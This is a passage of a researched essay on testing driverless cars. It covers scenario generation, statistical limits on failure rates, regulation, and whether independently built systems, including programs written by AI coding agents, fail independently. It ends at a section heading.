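Under the assumptions used for the parked van, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 62 m to stop. Approaching a zebra crossing at that speed is the car's worst decision, but the test doesn't assess it because the test starts with the car already going that fast.

In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), De Freitas, Censi and colleagues think that trolley cases have limited use for engineers and lawyers. They would keep the cases' diagnostic purpose, which is to learn from someone's behaviour what they take into account, but substantially change the premises and features. The resulting tests would be part of an examination in the rules of the road.

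Human learners don't take such a test. An examiner watches them drive for a short time and assumes they will use common sense in situations the test didn't cover. De Freitas and colleagues argue that we shouldn't assume this of cars, because engineers are still trying to build common sense into them.

For the parked van, the change might look like this:

| | Trolley case | Common-sense test |
|---|---|---|
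| Starting point | The child is in the road | The van comes into view |
| Options | Hit the child or the cyclist | Any safe speed and position in the lane |
| Outcome | Certain | Uncertain, and usually no child appears |
| What the tester records | Who is hit | When the car slows, and how much room it leaves |

Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas* summarizes the aim as driving that is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. A tester can measure some of these qualities without settling an ethical dispute. Uniformity, for instance, means the car approaches similar vans in similar ways. Predictability depends partly on what other people infer from the car's movements. If a car slows near a crossing for an unrelated reason, a pedestrian may assume it is giving way and step out.

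However, people can still disagree about what is "reasonable". De Freitas and colleagues discuss testing only at a high level, and a list of qualities isn't enough to determine how far a car may sacrifice comfort for safety or how fast it can drive past the van and still pass the test. Someone still has to set the pass mark, but their proposal improves the question because the tester now examines a decision the car has time to make.

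### From a sentence to a simulation

A tester who wants to examine many such decisions needs a supply of scenarios. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, researchers most often sort them into functional, logical and concrete scenarios. The parked-van example can be written at each level of detail:

- The functional scenario is a description in words. A child steps out from behind a parked vehicle while a cyclist blocks the way round.
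- The logical scenario gives ranges. The car is travelling at 30 to 60 km/h, and the child appears 5 to 40 m ahead.
- The concrete scenario fixes every number, such as 50 km/h and 15 m, so that a simulator can run it.

People can debate a requirement most easily in words, but a simulator can check it only with numbers. Turning the words into numbers means choosing ranges of values, and each range adds an assumption. If the speed range in the logical scenario starts at 30 km/h, no test within that range will show whether the car should have been driving at 20 km/h.

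*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three established ways to produce scenarios. Experts can derive them from rules and experience, software can extract them from recorded traffic, or a search algorithm can look for dangerous ones. A search typically runs a concrete scenario, scores how close the car came to a crash, changes the scenario's numbers slightly and keeps the more dangerous version.

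At 50 km/h the car needs 19 m to stop. A search that starts with the child 30 m ahead will therefore move the child closer until collisions begin. If it rewards only collisions, it may keep going to 5 m. The car covers that distance in under 0.4 s, before its brakes act, so the crash does not test the braking. A useful search has to check that some reasonable way of driving, including a slower approach, would have avoided the harm.

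Language models can now write the scenarios. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts with a harmless scene described in words. A language model adds one road user who creates a danger. To keep the danger plausible, the model draws on 27 driving regulations, 100 questions from driving-licence tests and 14 common types of situation that lead to crashes. The software turns the resulting scene into a script for a simulator and adds ten background vehicles. It then adjusts the paths of the four that matter most, so that they crowd the car being tested and block its view while still moving smoothly.

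One result closely resembles the parked-van example. A pedestrian emerges from behind a parked truck, one vehicle in the next lane blocks the escape route, and another hides the pedestrian from the car.

Across 800 generated scenarios, three simulated driving systems crashed 82% of the time on average, compared with 75% with the best of five earlier methods and 40% to 49% with the other four. Adjusting six vehicles instead of four lowered the rate to 78%, perhaps because the disorder made the cars drive more cautiously.

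Liu and colleagues also recreated two scenarios on a closed road with a real vehicle, 15 times each. The vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian emerging from a hidden spot in 73% of runs, even though the team had limited its speed for safety. Thirty licensed drivers who watched videos of the simulated scenarios rated them 4.8 out of 5 for plausibility.

The track tests are good evidence that the method finds real weaknesses. The collision rate is a less reliable measure, since a generator can raise it by leaving the car no way to avoid a crash. The adjusted vehicles also follow a script, so they can't brake or make room as a human driver might. For ethical testing, the method is mainly useful because it can produce situations with blocked escape routes on demand. Its scores record whether the car crashed and how well it drove, but not whom it put at risk or whether that was justified.

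### Who is missing from the scenarios

The December 2025 survey of generative methods finds ethics underdeveloped in this field and warns that a set of scenarios can be "technically diverse but ethically incomplete". Most systems based on two common kinds of image-generating model leave out much of the variety among pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. The survey rated six systems in detail on how well they represent these people, on a scale from 0.1 to 1, and three scored 0.25 or less.

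The mix of scenarios used to tune a car can affect how it divides risk between its passengers and other road users. If engineers use many scenarios with lorries and few with bicycles, the car may get better at protecting its passengers but no better at protecting cyclists, and its overall test score will still rise.

The survey proposes a checklist covering such matters as bias, privacy and agreement with safety standards. Applied to two systems, it shows that one lacks privacy safeguards and the other has too few vulnerable road users. A developer could fill all such gaps in the scenarios and still have no standard for judging what the car does when it can't protect both a child and a cyclist.

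### What companies do

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test driving systems, each at a different company, in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. The companies plan tests for each function instead of following a fixed sequence, so parking and motorway driving get different scenarios and criteria.

Nearly all the interviewees described testing in stages, from simulated models to real software, then real hardware and finally a whole vehicle. Simulation is a cheap and safe way to test rare or dangerous situations. Test tracks add real sensors, and public roads also expose the car to unexpected events. Companies then look at collisions, success rates, how often a person had to intervene, passenger comfort and how many kinds of scenario the tests have covered.

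The interviewees have no single criterion for when to stop testing. Some set requirements before a round of testing and check the results against them. One described releasing a system in stages, each with a mileage target. Two said they rely partly on engineering experience when the boundary is unclear, and two said that time and resources limit how much they test. Another distinguished between certification scenarios, which set a minimum, and comparison with human drivers, which sets a higher standard.

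None of the interviewees reported an established method for deciding when a collection of scenarios is complete or realistic enough. They also had no generally effective way to decide what counts as "safe enough", a question one interviewee linked to ethical and legal judgement as well as engineering. Ordinary release decisions therefore already involve the dispute about values, even at companies that never test a trolley case.

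Some failures in moral tests happen only occasionally and do not recur under the same conditions, so a difference between two paired runs may be due to chance. A trained network can also behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the car's computer, so a car that treats adults and children alike in the laboratory needs testing again with the compressed network.

Nine interviews are too few to show how common any practice is. The researchers recruited seven of the nine interviewees through people they already knew, and none was based in the United States, where Waymo operates. The study is stronger evidence that experienced testers lack a stopping rule than that nobody has one.

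### What 300 clean tests show

Statistics can supply part of a stopping rule. If a car fails in a share *p* of situations of some kind, the probability that it passes *n* random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 300 tests gives

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01.

A tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests. Even with no failures in the 40 scenarios that Mbrice and colleagues used, the failure rate could have been as high as about 7%.

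A 1% limit is not very reassuring for something as serious as hitting a child. To show with the same confidence that a car fails less than once in a million such situations, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure. At a minute each, a thousand simulators could finish them in just over two days, so the number of runs alone doesn't rule out testing in simulation, though it does rule out using a test track.

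The calculation assumes that the tester draws scenarios at random from the situations the car will meet, and that the results are independent. Three hundred versions of the parked-van scenario that differ only in the child's coat are closer to one test than to 300. Tests drawn from dry streets in daylight give no limit for wet streets at night. A set that covers every pair of conditions is good for finding bugs, but it isn't a random sample of traffic either.

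Scenarios from a search or a language model deliberately break the assumption. The 82% crash rate that Liu and colleagues report comes from scenarios built to cause crashes, so it doesn't measure how often the cars would crash in traffic. Similarly, when engineers repair a fault and the car then passes the scenarios that exposed it, they learn only that it now passes those scenarios. They need a fresh sample to claim a lower failure rate.

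Testing moral relations that compare probabilities also takes many runs. A car that chose at random between hitting a person and hitting a boar would hit the person in three or fewer of ten runs 17% of the time, so three such hits in ten are only weak evidence that a car is more likely to spare people. Telling a true 40–60 split from an even one takes about 200 runs.

These figures can't be interpreted until someone has defined a failure. Suppose a car meets 300 versions of the parked van and always brakes in its lane. It never fails under D'Amato and colleagues' hierarchy, so its failure rate by that standard is probably below 1%. If swerving would have caused less total harm in 90 of the runs, a tester who wants to minimize harm would count 90 failures, or 30%. Testers should report both figures and name the standard behind each, so that a regulator can see how much the failure rate depends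 on the choice of standard.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators increasingly want evidence about unusual situations, but their rules give little guidance on what a car should do in a true dilemma. UN Regulation 157 was written for automated lane keeping, where a human driver must be ready to take over, not for driverless cars. It requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. That would settle the case of the pedestrian and the empty opposite lane, but not the case of the parked van, where steering away from the child may mean hitting the cyclist.

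In the European Union, manufacturers must show that a driving system is acceptably safe before they can sell it. According to Song, Ye and colleagues, this includes defining performance requirements, testing against them, keeping a safety management system and validating any simulator used. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics or prioritizing people inside the car over those outside. Testers can check the ban on personal characteristics with paired runs, as in the fairness relation. They could look for favouritism towards passengers by running the same scenario with the car empty and then occupied.

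Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that hold driverless cars to at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. Testers can then compare a car with such a driver, but the result will depend on how the principles describe that driver, including how fast the driver would pass a parked van.

The United States has no federal test of this kind yet. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists a planned NHTSA rule on "behavioral competencies", meaning things a driving system must be able to do, with tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". NHTSA has not formally proposed the rule, and the agenda scheduled a first request for public comment for October 2026. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes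 Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies.

Tsipursky (2026) argues in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* that the new standards should cover exceptional situations as well as ordinary driving. Manufacturers would have to identify conditions in which normal rules may conflict with emergency directions or with the safety of people outside the car. They would also have to demonstrate what the car does in each, including when its confidence drops. Remote helpers would have defined powers, and regulators would know how the company logs the helpers' decisions and how quickly it can withdraw their authority.

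This proposal suits the failures regulators have documented. A test with a police officer waving traffic through a red light has an agreed answer, and limits on remote helpers would apply directly to the Austin case, in which a helper's wrong reply sent a car past a school bus. But manufacturers can identify only the conditions they think of, and a demonstration can't settle a conflict when each of the car's options has defenders.

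Objective tests will therefore probably cover the undisputed part of the problem first, which is also where cars have been failing. But a manufacturer that knows the exact test can tune its car to pass it. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing the logical scenario and the pass mark, then randomly choosing the concrete values on the day of the test, such as whether a child appears at 15 m or 22 m.

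## Do differently built systems fail independently?

Showing that a car fails in fewer than one in a million situations takes about three million test runs without a failure, while showing that it fails in fewer than one in a thousand takes only about 3,000. Developers could therefore try to reach the lower failure rate with far fewer tests by building two driving systems, testing each one 3,000 times and letting either of them apply the brakes. If each system missed one child in a thousand and their failures were unrelated, both would miss the same child in only one case in a million (0.001 × 0.001).

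The multiplication works only if the failures are independent, meaning that when one system fails, the other is no more likely to fail than usual. Experiments and theory both suggest that failures are rarely independent. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When Does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, call the reasoning attractive because proving that a single piece of software is extremely reliable is so expensive.

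### Copies and alternatives

Redundancy means having more than one component for the same job. If a car has two identical cameras and a cable works loose on one, the other still works. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky point out in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that copies do not help with design mistakes, because every copy contains the same mistake. If detection software misses a child half hidden by a van, a second copy looking at the same picture will miss the child too.

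Diversity means building components differently so that they are less likely to fail together. A car might combine a camera with lidar, or use detection software from two companies. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) cites the North American blackout of 2003, when backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems because they were too similar.

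A coincident failure occurs when two or more systems fail on the same input, for whatever reason. In a common-cause failure, they fail for a shared reason, such as low sun dazzling their cameras. Some coincident failures happen by chance, and common causes produce more of them.

Software doesn't wear out, and a program that fails on an input will normally fail every time it receives exactly that input. Its probability of failure comes from uncertainty about which inputs will arrive, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modeling software design diversity*. A failure rate of one in a thousand means that the program cannot handle one in a thousand of the situations it meets.

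The best-known way to seek diversity in software is N-version programming. Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, quote its standard definition, "the independent generation of N ≥ 2 functionally equivalent programs from the same initial specification". A computer runs all the versions at once and usually follows the majority. If three versions each fail with probability *p* and do so independently, the majority is wrong with probability

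3*p*² − 2*p*³,

which is about three in a million when *p* is 0.001.

By the 1980s, engineers were using pairs of programs in the Airbus A310's flap controls and in railway signalling around Gothenburg. If the two railway programs gave different outputs, the signals turned red. A moving car has no equally safe response to such a mismatch, because a sudden stop can cause a crash behind it. If either of two systems can trigger the brakes, the car also brakes for false alarms from both.

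### Twenty-seven programs for one radar problem

In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported an experiment testing whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of a program that was part of a simplified anti-missile system. The program checked 15 conditions on a set of radar points, such as whether they would fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any books but were not to discuss the work with each other.

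Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their output with that of a program they had good reason to trust. Any difference in the 241 output values counted as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on about 126 inputs, given each program's failure rate. Two or more failed on 1,255 inputs, which is 100 standard deviations above that prediction. On two of these inputs, eight programs failed.

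Programs written in different states also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot about 180°. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

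A second program still helped a lot. According to the published failure counts, the average program failed about 700 times in the million tests, while the average pair failed together about 13 times, a 54-fold improvement. Squaring the average failure rate gives half a joint failure in a million tests, which would have been an improvement of about 1,400-fold.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment tested one hypothesis on one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, but they did not conclude that it never works.

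### The same problem, forty years later

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They kept the original specification, the 200 entry tests and the million random inputs. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 combinations, 48 of which produced a program that passed the entry tests.

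Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 115 inputs. They did so on 429, which is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times in 1986. The lower ratio is weak evidence that the agents were more independent than the students, because one very poor program raised the expected number. It failed 10,469 times, more than all the others put together, and a program that fails so often will coincide with others by chance. It accounts for about 85 of the expected 115. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, independence would produce fewer than three coincident failures, and there were 419.

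Changing the agent or the language made little difference to whether programs failed on the same inputs. In 210 pairs, both programs failed at least once, and in 121 of these they failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems.

Most of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

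Ron and colleagues also took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. However, much of the improvement came from outvoting the one poor program. Without it, the average single program failed about 173 times, not far above 131. Voting could not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it.

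These results also weaken the case for a popular testing shortcut that Knight and Leveson describe, in which testers run two versions on a huge number of inputs and accept the output whenever the versions agree, without working out the correct answer. Disagreement is useful because it shows that at least one version is wrong. But programs with the same circle mistake agreed with each other, so this method would have accepted their wrong answers.

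Whether a few of the recorded failures were errors depends on how one reads the specification. It allowed two ways of measuring an angle, which are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the specification's rounding rule. Programs that used one way were recorded as failing because the reference program used the other.

The experiment covers a single task, and each combination produced only one program. The stronger models that have appeared since may well make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes can still coincide.

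### Why hard inputs produce joint failures

A year before Knight and Leveson published their results, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors* why programs written in complete isolation should be expected to fail together.

Imagine all the programs that different teams might write from one specification. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of them that would fail on input *x*, so that θ(*x*) measures how hard the input is. If two teams work separately, the probability that both of their programs fail on that particular input is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs the programs will meet gives

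P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure rate, and E[θ]² is the rate at which two such programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. It can't be negative, so on average the programs fail together at a rate of at least E[θ]², and at exactly that rate only if every input is equally hard.

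Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and every version fails on half of those and never on the rest. Each version then fails 0.5% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.005² = 0.000025. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times higher.

The two versions' failures are related, even though the teams never communicated, because both versions face the same situations. If one version fails, the situation must be a hard one, so the other version's chance of failing rises from 0.5% to 50%.

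Two companies that have never shared code may still build systems that miss the same child, because some situations are hard for all detection software. Almost any system can easily detect a child standing in the open in daylight, but a child at dusk with only a shoulder showing beyond a van is hard for all of them to detect.

Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a hypothetical but plausible case in which some inputs were harder than others and the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000. A vote among five programs reduced failures about a hundredfold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, whereas five would have been enough if failures were independent.

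Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60% of possible programs fail on an input, a single program fails with probability 0.6, a majority of three with probability 0.648 and a majority of five with probability 0.683. In the example where 1% of situations are hard and each version fails on exactly half of those, a majority vote is no better than a single version, however many versions vote. Letting any one version apply the brakes does help in this example, because two versions both miss only a quarter of the hard situations.

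The formula describes the average pair. A particular pair might never fail together, or might fail together every time one fails, and testing each system separately can't show which. After 3,000 runs of each system without a failure, engineers can conclude that the pair fails together less than once in a thousand situations, since it cannot fail more often than either system does. To claim less than once in a million, they need evidence about how often the two systems fail in the same situations. If that evidence comes from testing alone, they must run the pair about three million times without a joint failure.

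### Making different things hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input that is hard for method A might be easy for method B, so each method has its own difficulty, θA and θB. The probability of a joint failure becomes

P(both fail) = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

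The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two systems can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

How much better depends on the overlap. Suppose again that 1% of situations are hard for each method and that each version fails on half of its own hard situations:

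| Share of A's hard situations that are also hard for B | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0025 | 100 times |
| 50% | 0.00125 | 50 times |
| 10% | 0.00025 | 10 times |
| 1% | 0.000025 | The same |
| 0 | 0 | Never fail together |

Halving the overlap is worthwhile because it halves the number of joint failures. But the methods would have to share only 1% of their hard situations to fail together as rarely as independent methods would, and engineers would need a lot of evidence to claim that.

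Nominally different methods aren't enough to make systems fail independently. In a 1991 paper that Baudry and Monperrus cite, Kelly and colleagues distinguished random diversity, where teams simply work separately, from enforced diversity, where someone explicitly tries to have them use different algorithms or data structures. Ron and colleagues conclude that changing the agent, model or language did not create a fundamentally different method. To avoid the circle mistake, a manager would have had to require different geometry, which is hard to do without already suspecting where the mistake will be.

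Keeping the teams apart also has drawbacks. When one team finds an error in the specification, correcting it for everyone removes a shared cause of failure. But Salako and Strigini note that the correction may also pass one team's view of the problem on to the others. They report that Boeing decided against diverse application software for its 777 because isolating the teams would have hindered communication between them. They think some communication may be worthwhile if it makes each version much more reliable and only slightly increases the overlap in their failures. That seems right, though they offer no general rule for deciding how much communication to allow.

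### Cameras, lidar and neural networks

The programs in these experiments followed instructions that people or agents wrote. A driverless car's perception software learns from examples, so the mistakes of differently built perception systems might overlap more or less than the mistakes of these programs did.

Bloomfield and colleagues studied diversity on a self-driving golf cart as part of TIGARS, a British–Japanese project. The cart measured distances with a stereo camera and lidar, and the lidar was also supposed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In a small test room, the lidar sometimes missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance. Although the two sensors work on different physical principles, the lidar was a weak backup where the camera could not see. This fault had not appeared in the team's computer simulations.

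The project also found that retraining a neural network can introduce new errors even when its overall accuracy improves. The researchers trained a neural network to recognize attacks on a computer network and then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 cases wrong that it had previously got right, so nearly half of its remaining errors were new. Retraining a car's camera network could likewise improve its average score but make it miss some objects that it used to recognize when the lidar missed them. The car would then lose a benefit of diversity, possibly without anyone noticing. Bloomfield and colleagues did not observe this in a vehicle, but they had no evidence to rule it out.

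Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured how much the errors of different detectors overlap. They propose scoring a group of detectors on coverage, the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty, the share that all of them get right. False detections count as errors in both scores. If two detectors look at a street with a person, a bicycle and a dog, and both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. No voting method can score higher than the coverage, because voting cannot recover an object that every detector missed.

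They tested seven detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. Adding coverage and certainty errors gives the combined error rate of a pair, from which one can work out the most that independence would allow:

| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Most that independence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n (same family) | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD (the best pair) | 7.1% | 3.9% |

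All three pairs of detectors shared more errors than we would expect if they failed independently, and the pair from the same family shared the most. Three detectors from that family were all wrong on 13.1% of objects, a larger share than two dissimilar detectors both got wrong.

The benefit was also much smaller than in the radar experiment. The best pair reduced errors by a factor of less than three, while the average pair of students' programs reduced them by a factor of 54. This is partly because each detector was wrong about a fifth of the time, so even independent errors would have allowed only a fivefold reduction.

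Coverage is an upper limit that a real vote may fall well short of. When Nagao and Machida fed five cameras into copies of the same detector, coverage rose from 81% to 90%. But under majority voting, a standard accuracy score fell from 0.52 to 0.37 because the vote discarded objects that only one or two cameras had found. With different detectors on a single camera, a vote among four scored 0.61, but a vote among five scored 0.56, lower than the best single detector's 0.59.

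The images came from one simulated town, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The scores also weight all objects equally, so a missed child counts no more than a missed parked car. To learn how two detectors would perform at the parked van, a developer would have to measure their overlap on partly hidden children, because the average overlap could look good even if both missed the same children.

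In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov still recommend diversity for driverless cars, including sensors from different manufacturers, different training data and different network designs. They advise developers not to assume that these systems fail independently, and to use experimental data on how their failures correlate where possible. The evidence supports this advice, since adding a different system usually helps, but the size of the benefit has to be measured by testing the two together.

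### What different systems still share

Two driving systems can come from different companies and still depend on many of the same things. Any of these could defeat both at the parked van:

| What they share | How both could fail |
|---|---|
| Specification | It allows 50 km/h past the van, and both systems obey it |
| Hard inputs | It is dusk, and only the child's shoulder is visible |
| Training data | Both networks learned from recordings with few children |
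| Sensors | Both detectors use one camera, and its lens is dirty |
| Maps | The map omits a school zone, so both systems choose too high a speed |
| Evidence | Both planners receive the same list of objects, and the child is not on it |

Some of these causes are easier to remove than others. A company can add a second camera or buy a second map. Finding training data that really differs is harder, because companies record similar streets and a rare situation will be rare in all their recordings. Separate sensors on one car also share a viewpoint, so neither the camera nor the lidar can detect the child while the child is completely behind the van. Slowing down would protect the child in that case, and a car with one system can slow down as well as a car with two.

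A shared specification is the hardest cause of joint failures to detect. Two systems that follow the same bad rule will both pass every test based on that rule, and comparing them won't expose the error because they agree.

Shared evidence is easy to overlook because the systems that use it may be very different. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, study groups of AI agents that vote on changes to computer systems. They point out that three agents reading the same corrupted data amount to one witness. Their subject is not driving, but the statistics are the same. If *F*₁ and *F*₂ record whether two systems fail and *Z* records whether a shared source is faulty, then

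Cov(*F*₁, *F*₂) = E[Cov(*F*₁, *F*₂ | *Z*)] + Cov(E[*F*₁ | *Z*], E[*F*₂ | *Z*]).

The first term is the relation between the failures that remains once the state of the source is known. The second term comes from the source itself and can be large even when the first is zero.

Suppose a camera's lens is dirty in one situation in a thousand. Two detectors that use the camera each fail 90% of the time when the lens is dirty and 0.1% of the time when it is clean, and their failures are otherwise independent. Each detector fails about 0.19% of the time overall. If their failures were fully independent, both would fail in about 3.6 situations in a million, but they actually both fail in about 811. The dirty lens causes nearly all of these joint failures, and better detection software would not prevent them unless it could cope with the dirt.

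He and Yu suggest counting the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough voters to decide the result. Suppose a car keeps its speed past the van if two of three detectors report a clear road. If all three use one camera, a single camera fault can be enough, even if three companies wrote the software. If each has its own sensor, two sensor faults are needed. If two votes are still enough, adding more detectors to the same camera does not help. A remote assistant who looks only at the car's own camera images counts as another detector on that camera.

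The count includes only the faults that engineers have listed. Three detectors with separate sensors may still share a power supply or a software mistake, in which case a single fault can make all three fail. He and Yu prove that discovering another shared cause can lower the count but never raise it, so an incomplete list can only make the car look safer than it is.

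## Can diversity help when the dispute is about values?

Engineers can measure how much a second driving system helps if they know what counts as a failure, but people disagree about that in ethically difficult situations. Madahar and Ashmore (2019), in *Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems*, nevertheless argue that diversity is worth more in autonomous systems than in traditional safety-critical software, where it has proved difficult and expensive. They expect machine learning to make different versions cheaper to produce, and they expect larger benefits because nobody can state precisely what an autonomous system should do.

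If a specification is exact, two correct programs give the same output, and a second program is useful only for catching mistakes. The requirement "Pass the parked van with reasonable care" is not exact, so one system might pass at 38 km/h and another at 45 km/h without either having a bug. Comparing them would show engineers that the requirement is incomplete.

Madahar and Ashmore distinguish diversity within a vehicle from diversity across a fleet. A car with several systems can take only one path, so something must combine the systems' outputs. Across a fleet, each car can follow its own system.

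### Three voters in one car

The usual way to combine answers is a majority vote. If three systems are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

Both cases can occur in the same car. Suppose each system is right 95.6% of the time in nine-tenths of situations and 40% of the time in the rest, which averages 90%. The majority is then right about 93% of the time overall, not 97.2%, and in the hard situations the vote lowers the success rate from 40% to 35%. Eckhardt and Lee's result implies that voting can fail in the very situations engineers wanted it for.

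These calculations assume that there is a right answer, as there is when the systems vote on whether a child is standing beside the van. But when three planners vote on whether to brake or swerve, each may be carrying out its designers' values perfectly. In that case, the vote counts the designers' values rather than cancelling errors, and the result depends on who chose the planners.

With the invented risks from the parked van example, a planner that minimizes total risk would brake, and so would one that follows D'Amato and colleagues' hierarchy. A planner that protects whoever faces the highest risk would swerve. If these three voted, the car would brake, two to one. If the company replaced the total-risk planner with one that equalizes risks, the car would swerve, two to one. Choosing which planners vote is therefore a way of writing the specification, though it may look neutral.

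Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, would make the public the voters. They used Moral Machine data to model the preferences of about 1.3 million people, and their software combines these models to choose an outcome in a new dilemma. This system is harder for a company to rig than a panel of three planners, but it has the same unrepresentative sample and fixed list of features as the Moral Machine.

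### When a majority has no favourite

A vote among consistent planners can also produce an inconsistent result. Suppose the car at the parked van can brake in its lane, swerve fully to the left, or make a small swerve that leaves both the child and the cyclist in some danger. Three planners rank these options as follows:

| Planner's aim | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
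| Endanger nobody new | Brake in lane | Small swerve | Full swerve |
| Cause the least total harm | Small swerve | Full swerve | Brake in lane |
| Endanger only one person, preferably not the child | Full swerve | Brake in lane | Small swerve |

Two of the three prefer braking to a small swerve, two prefer a small swerve to a full one, and two prefer a full swerve to braking. Whichever option the car takes, a majority would have preferred another. If the software compares the options in pairs and drops the loser each time, the order of the comparisons determines the winner. Censi and colleagues proved that a single rulebook never produces a cycle like this, but the proof does not cover a vote among several rulebooks.

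Averaging the planners' answers is no better. If one planner would steer 2 m to the left of an obstacle and another 2 m to the right, the average path runs straight into it.

Choosing an approach speed is much easier. Suppose three systems propose 30, 38 and 50 km/h as the van comes into view, and each ranks speeds by how close they are to its own proposal. The median, 38 km/h, beats any other speed in a majority vote, so the votes can't form a cycle in which every speed loses to another. If a fault made the third system propose 90 km/h instead of 50, the median would still be 38. The designers could also let any system veto a speed it rates as too high, which would give 30 km/h. A veto better protects a child who might be there, but it slows the car whenever one system is overly cautious. Choosing between the median and the veto is again a decision about who bears the risk.

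Vetoes work less well once the child is in view. One planner would veto swerving because it endangers the cyclist, and another might veto braking because the car would hit the child. The car would then have no permitted path.

### What unanimity is worth

Suppose three systems all pass the van at 50 km/h because they share a specification, and engineers think there is a 20% chance that the specification allows too high a speed. The systems would agree whether or not it does, so their agreement should leave the engineers' estimate at 20%.

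Now suppose three separate groups had each written their own specification. They might agree on 50 km/h with a probability of 90% if that speed is reasonable and 30% if it is too high. By Bayes' rule, their agreement would lower the chance that the speed is too high to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%.

Diversity in the other parts of the car doesn't provide this evidence. *Intrusion Resilience Systems for Modern Vehicles* (2023) points out that the car industry has many suppliers, so a manufacturer can buy different processors, operating systems and software libraries fairly easily. This can stop one fault from disabling most of the copies at once, but every copy will still follow the same speed rule. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest diversity among people, both within design and verification teams and between the organisations that develop a car and those that assess it.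 An assessor who didn't help write the rule about parked vans is more likely to question it, although people with similar training may still share a blind spot.

### Disagreement as a detector

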